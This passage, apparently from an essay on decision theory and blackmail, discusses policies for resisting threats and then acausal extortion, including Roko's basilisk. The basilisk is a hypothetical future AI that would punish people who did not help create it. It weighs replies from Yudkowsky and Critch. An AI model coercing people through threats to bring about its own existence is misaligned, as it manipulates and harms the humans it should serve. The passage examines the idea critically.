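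She could also give in at random. If a bluffer values the bread at ten times the effort of writing a letter, the letter isn't worth writing when she gives in less than one time in ten. Giving in that rarely would occasionally save a window without inviting more letters, but it works only on people who calculate whether a letter is worthwhile, and she has to know roughly what they stand to gain.

Some warnings sound like threats, but a policy of refusing threats does nothing to prevent the harm they describe. Suppose a builder tells a woman that her ceiling will fall in unless she pays for repairs. If the beams are rotten, the ceiling will fall even if she is known for never giving in. Her landlord says he will evict her unless she pays the rent. He would do so even if no tenant had ever given in to him, because he could replace her with a tenant who pays. Before she refuses on principle,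 she has to decide whether the harm would follow even if nobody gave in to such threats. An extortionist who knows this has an incentive to disguise his threat as a warning of this kind.

Schwarz suggests a different way to avoid being blackmailed. Someone proud or vengeful enough to prefer shared ruin to paying will refuse even if she follows CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. He also points out that no policy does best in every environment, since some could contain people who punish those who refuse as a matter of principle.

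### Threats that nobody has made

The argument about policies has led some people to worry about threats they have never received. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, the idea that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and didn't help create it. The AI can't send a message back in time, but according to the argument it doesn't need to, because people who foresee its policy will help it now, and that gives it a reason to have the policy. Writers call this acausal extortion because the two sides are supposed to influence each other by reasoning about each other, without any signal passing between them.

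The supposed evidence here is that someone thought of the demand. But she would probably have thought of it, or read about it, whether or not any such agent will ever exist, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Her reasoning might still reveal a good argument that such an agent is likely, but then all the support would come from that argument. The silence of distant agents doesn't reassure her either because, like the resident who is at sea until spring, they couldn't write to her whatever they intended.

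One reply is that imagined demands conflict and so cancel out. One possible AI might punish people for not helping it, a rival might punish them for helping, and a future civilisation might reward those who ignored both. Since she can't tell which of these agents will exist or what it will want, she has no more reason to obey one than another.

This reply is stronger here than it was against the mugger, because no speaker has made one possibility more credible by naming it. But the possibilities may still not cancel exactly. An agent that wants to exist has an obvious motive to reward people who help create it, while an agent that punishes them would need a more specific history. If the imagined punishment is bad enough, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities would determine her choice, and she would face the same problem she had with the mugger.

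A better reply looks at whether the agent's behaviour would depend on hers at all. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for people distressed by the idea, quotes a 2014 statement by Yudkowsky. He argues that by the time the AI could punish anyone, punishment would use up resources and gain it nothing, because it couldn't cause people to have helped in the past. He admits that this reasoning relies on CDT, and that he and others have challenged CDT on closely related problems. His further argument doesn't rely on CDT. An extortionist of this kind would much prefer to have people believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. It would have a reason to follow through only if a person knew it well enough to tell a sincere policy from a bluff, and he thinks nobody on Earth has that knowledge.

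If he is right, refusing and obeying lead to nearly the same treatment, which gives her a reason to refuse without inventing a rival AI to balance the first. This doesn't prove that the difference is zero, so it won't satisfy someone who allows unlimited stakes.

The post also draws on Andrew Critch, who thinks that if distant agents do influence one another in this way, there are probably very many of them, with shared norms, and that focusing on one hostile agent is misleading. The post's author compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, and calls the question unsettled. One reader agrees that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worries about what happens after people build advanced AI, when this reassurance would no longer apply.
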